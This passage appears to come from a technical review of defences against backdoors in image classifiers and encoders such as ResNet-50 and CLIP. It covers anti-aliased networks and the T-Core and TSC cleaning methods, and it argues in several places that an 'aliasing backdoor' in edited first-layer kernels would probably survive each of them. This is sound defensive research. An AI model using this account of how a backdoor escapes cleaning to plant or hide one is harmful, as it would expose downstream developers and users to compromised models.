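The trusted layer has to come from the same original model. Peng, Yang and colleagues explain in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) that separately trained networks of the same design usually arrange their channels differently. A first layer from another ResNet-50 might detect vertical edges in channel 5, while the suspect network uses that channel for patches of blue. Matching the channels by their outputs on sample pictures could reduce the problem, but two separately trained layers will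 not contain exactly the same kernels.

### Networks with built-in filters

One possible defence is to use a network that filters its signals before subsampling, such as those described in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, *Alias-Free ViT* and *Blending Anti-aliasing into Vision Transformer* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021). Wei and colleagues did not test such networks. They argue that adding the filters means changing the architecture and retraining the model from scratch, which people use pre-trained models to avoid.

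The smoothing experiment shows why a developer cannot simply add a strong filter to a finished network. Michaeli and Soudry calculate that a single filter for 16-pixel patches would have to remove all frequencies above half a cycle per patch, leaving only the lowest sixteenth of the range. Wei and colleagues' strongest smoothing, at a cutoff of 1.0, was milder than this, but it still reduced accuracy to 36 per cent when they retrained only the last layer. A network with such a strong filter has to learn its task from the filtered signal, or extract the fine detail before the filter removes it.

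This objection applies to converting an existing model, not to using one that had filters from the start. A supplier could train an anti-aliased network once, and developers could then download and fine-tune it like any other.

It is unknown whether an anti-aliased network would resist an attacker who edits its weights, because the studies of these networks measure the stability of untampered ones. An attacker with full access to the model file could change the filters as well as the kernels if the file stores both. Loading fixed filters from trusted code would protect the filters, but the attacker could still edit the kernels around them. The filters' strength and position would then determine how much they limit the attacker. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* does not filter the usual location of the backdoor.

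Wei and colleagues suggest that attackers might in theory also exploit max-pooling, another subsampling step, while average pooling blocks fine noise.

### Cleaning a model without knowing its backdoor

Other researchers have developed general methods for cleaning a suspect model, whatever backdoor it may contain. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, consider a developer who trusts neither the downloaded encoder nor the training data, and who can afford to train only a small part of the network. Their method, T-Core, searches for parts that are probably clean instead of trying to recognise poisoned ones. It works in four steps:

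1. It selects about 1 per cent of the training examples in each class, choosing those that keep the same neighbours from one layer of the network to the next. It then expands this selection into a larger clean set.
2. It deliberately spoils the encoder's performance by adjusting the normalisation layers, which rescale signals and hold less than 1 per cent of the weights.
3. It relearns the task on the clean set by adjusting only a strength between 0 and 1 for each channel. Channels that end up with a high strength are useful for the real task, so the method trusts them.
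4. It keeps about 90 per cent of the channels in each layer, gives the others new random weights, and trains those together with the final layers.

T-Core reduced the success rate of five attacks on encoders to 6.5 per cent or less when only the encoder was poisoned. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 29. Gains are possible because T-Core adapts part of the encoder to the new task, while the undefended models kept theirs frozen. The largest loss was on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images (Pets has even fewer), and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when data are scarce. On a vision transformer, T-Core stopped two encoder attacks but lowered accuracy by about 1 and 4 points. A complete run on a ResNet-18 with 50,000 images took under 20 minutes.

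The aliasing backdoor was not among the five attacks, and T-Core would probably leave most of it in place. The edited kernels still do their normal work on ordinary pictures, so the method would probably treat them as trustworthy. In a ResNet-50 it would keep about 58 of the 64 edited kernels. A trigger picture made to produce the same output from the edited layer as the target picture would still match it in those 58 channels. The outputs of the six new kernels would differ between the two pictures, but it is unclear whether this would change the network's answer.

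Zhang and colleagues also tested the channel-pruning method CLP, but no setting gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate on their fine-tuned models. Pruning is poorly suited to removing an aliasing backdoor because removing some of the first layer's channels does not disturb the match in the others.

Peng and colleagues propose a different method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). It uses the fact that one can reorder the channels of a layer without changing what the network computes, provided that the next layer's weights follow the same order. TSC makes a copy of the suspect model and reorders its channels to be as different as possible from the original. It then connects the two versions by a curve,

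γ(t) = (1 − t)² A + 2t(1 − t) C + t² B,

where A holds the weights of the suspect model, B those of the reordered copy, and C a third set that the defender trains on clean data. The models along the curve learn to handle ordinary inputs, but nothing in the training preserves their response to a trigger. TSC takes the model at t = 0.4, which is 36 per cent A, 48 per cent C and 16 per cent B. A second curve, back towards the suspect model, recovers some of the lost accuracy. For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues repeat the whole procedure three times.

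TSC was tested against eleven attacks on ordinary classifiers and two on self-supervised encoders. In every reported classifier test, it cut the attack's success rate to below 15 per cent, the threshold set for a successful defence. In most of these tests it lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 9 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. It also withstood adaptive attacks, in which the attacker trained the backdoor to survive along the kind of curve TSC uses.

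TSC requires clean data, usually 5 per cent of the training set, and the ability to repeat the original training procedure. If the pre-training data is private, the defender has to find a substitute. For CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned pictures, Peng and colleagues used a public collection of about 120,000 pictures. With this substitute, TSC reduced one attack's success rate from at least 97.9 per cent to below 2 per cent.

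Peng and colleagues did not test an aliasing backdoor either, and the reordering should do nothing against one in the first layer. If every edited kernel gives the same output for the triggered picture as for the target, so does any mixture of those kernels, such as 36 per cent of one and 16 per cent of another. Only the trained part, C, can break the match, by changing the balance of weights inside each kernel. As in ordinary fine-tuning, clean pictures give training little reason to restore the original balance. However, the three rounds of TSC add up to 1,200 epochs on the small clean set, and only an experiment could show whether that much training would shift the first layer enough to stop the triggers.
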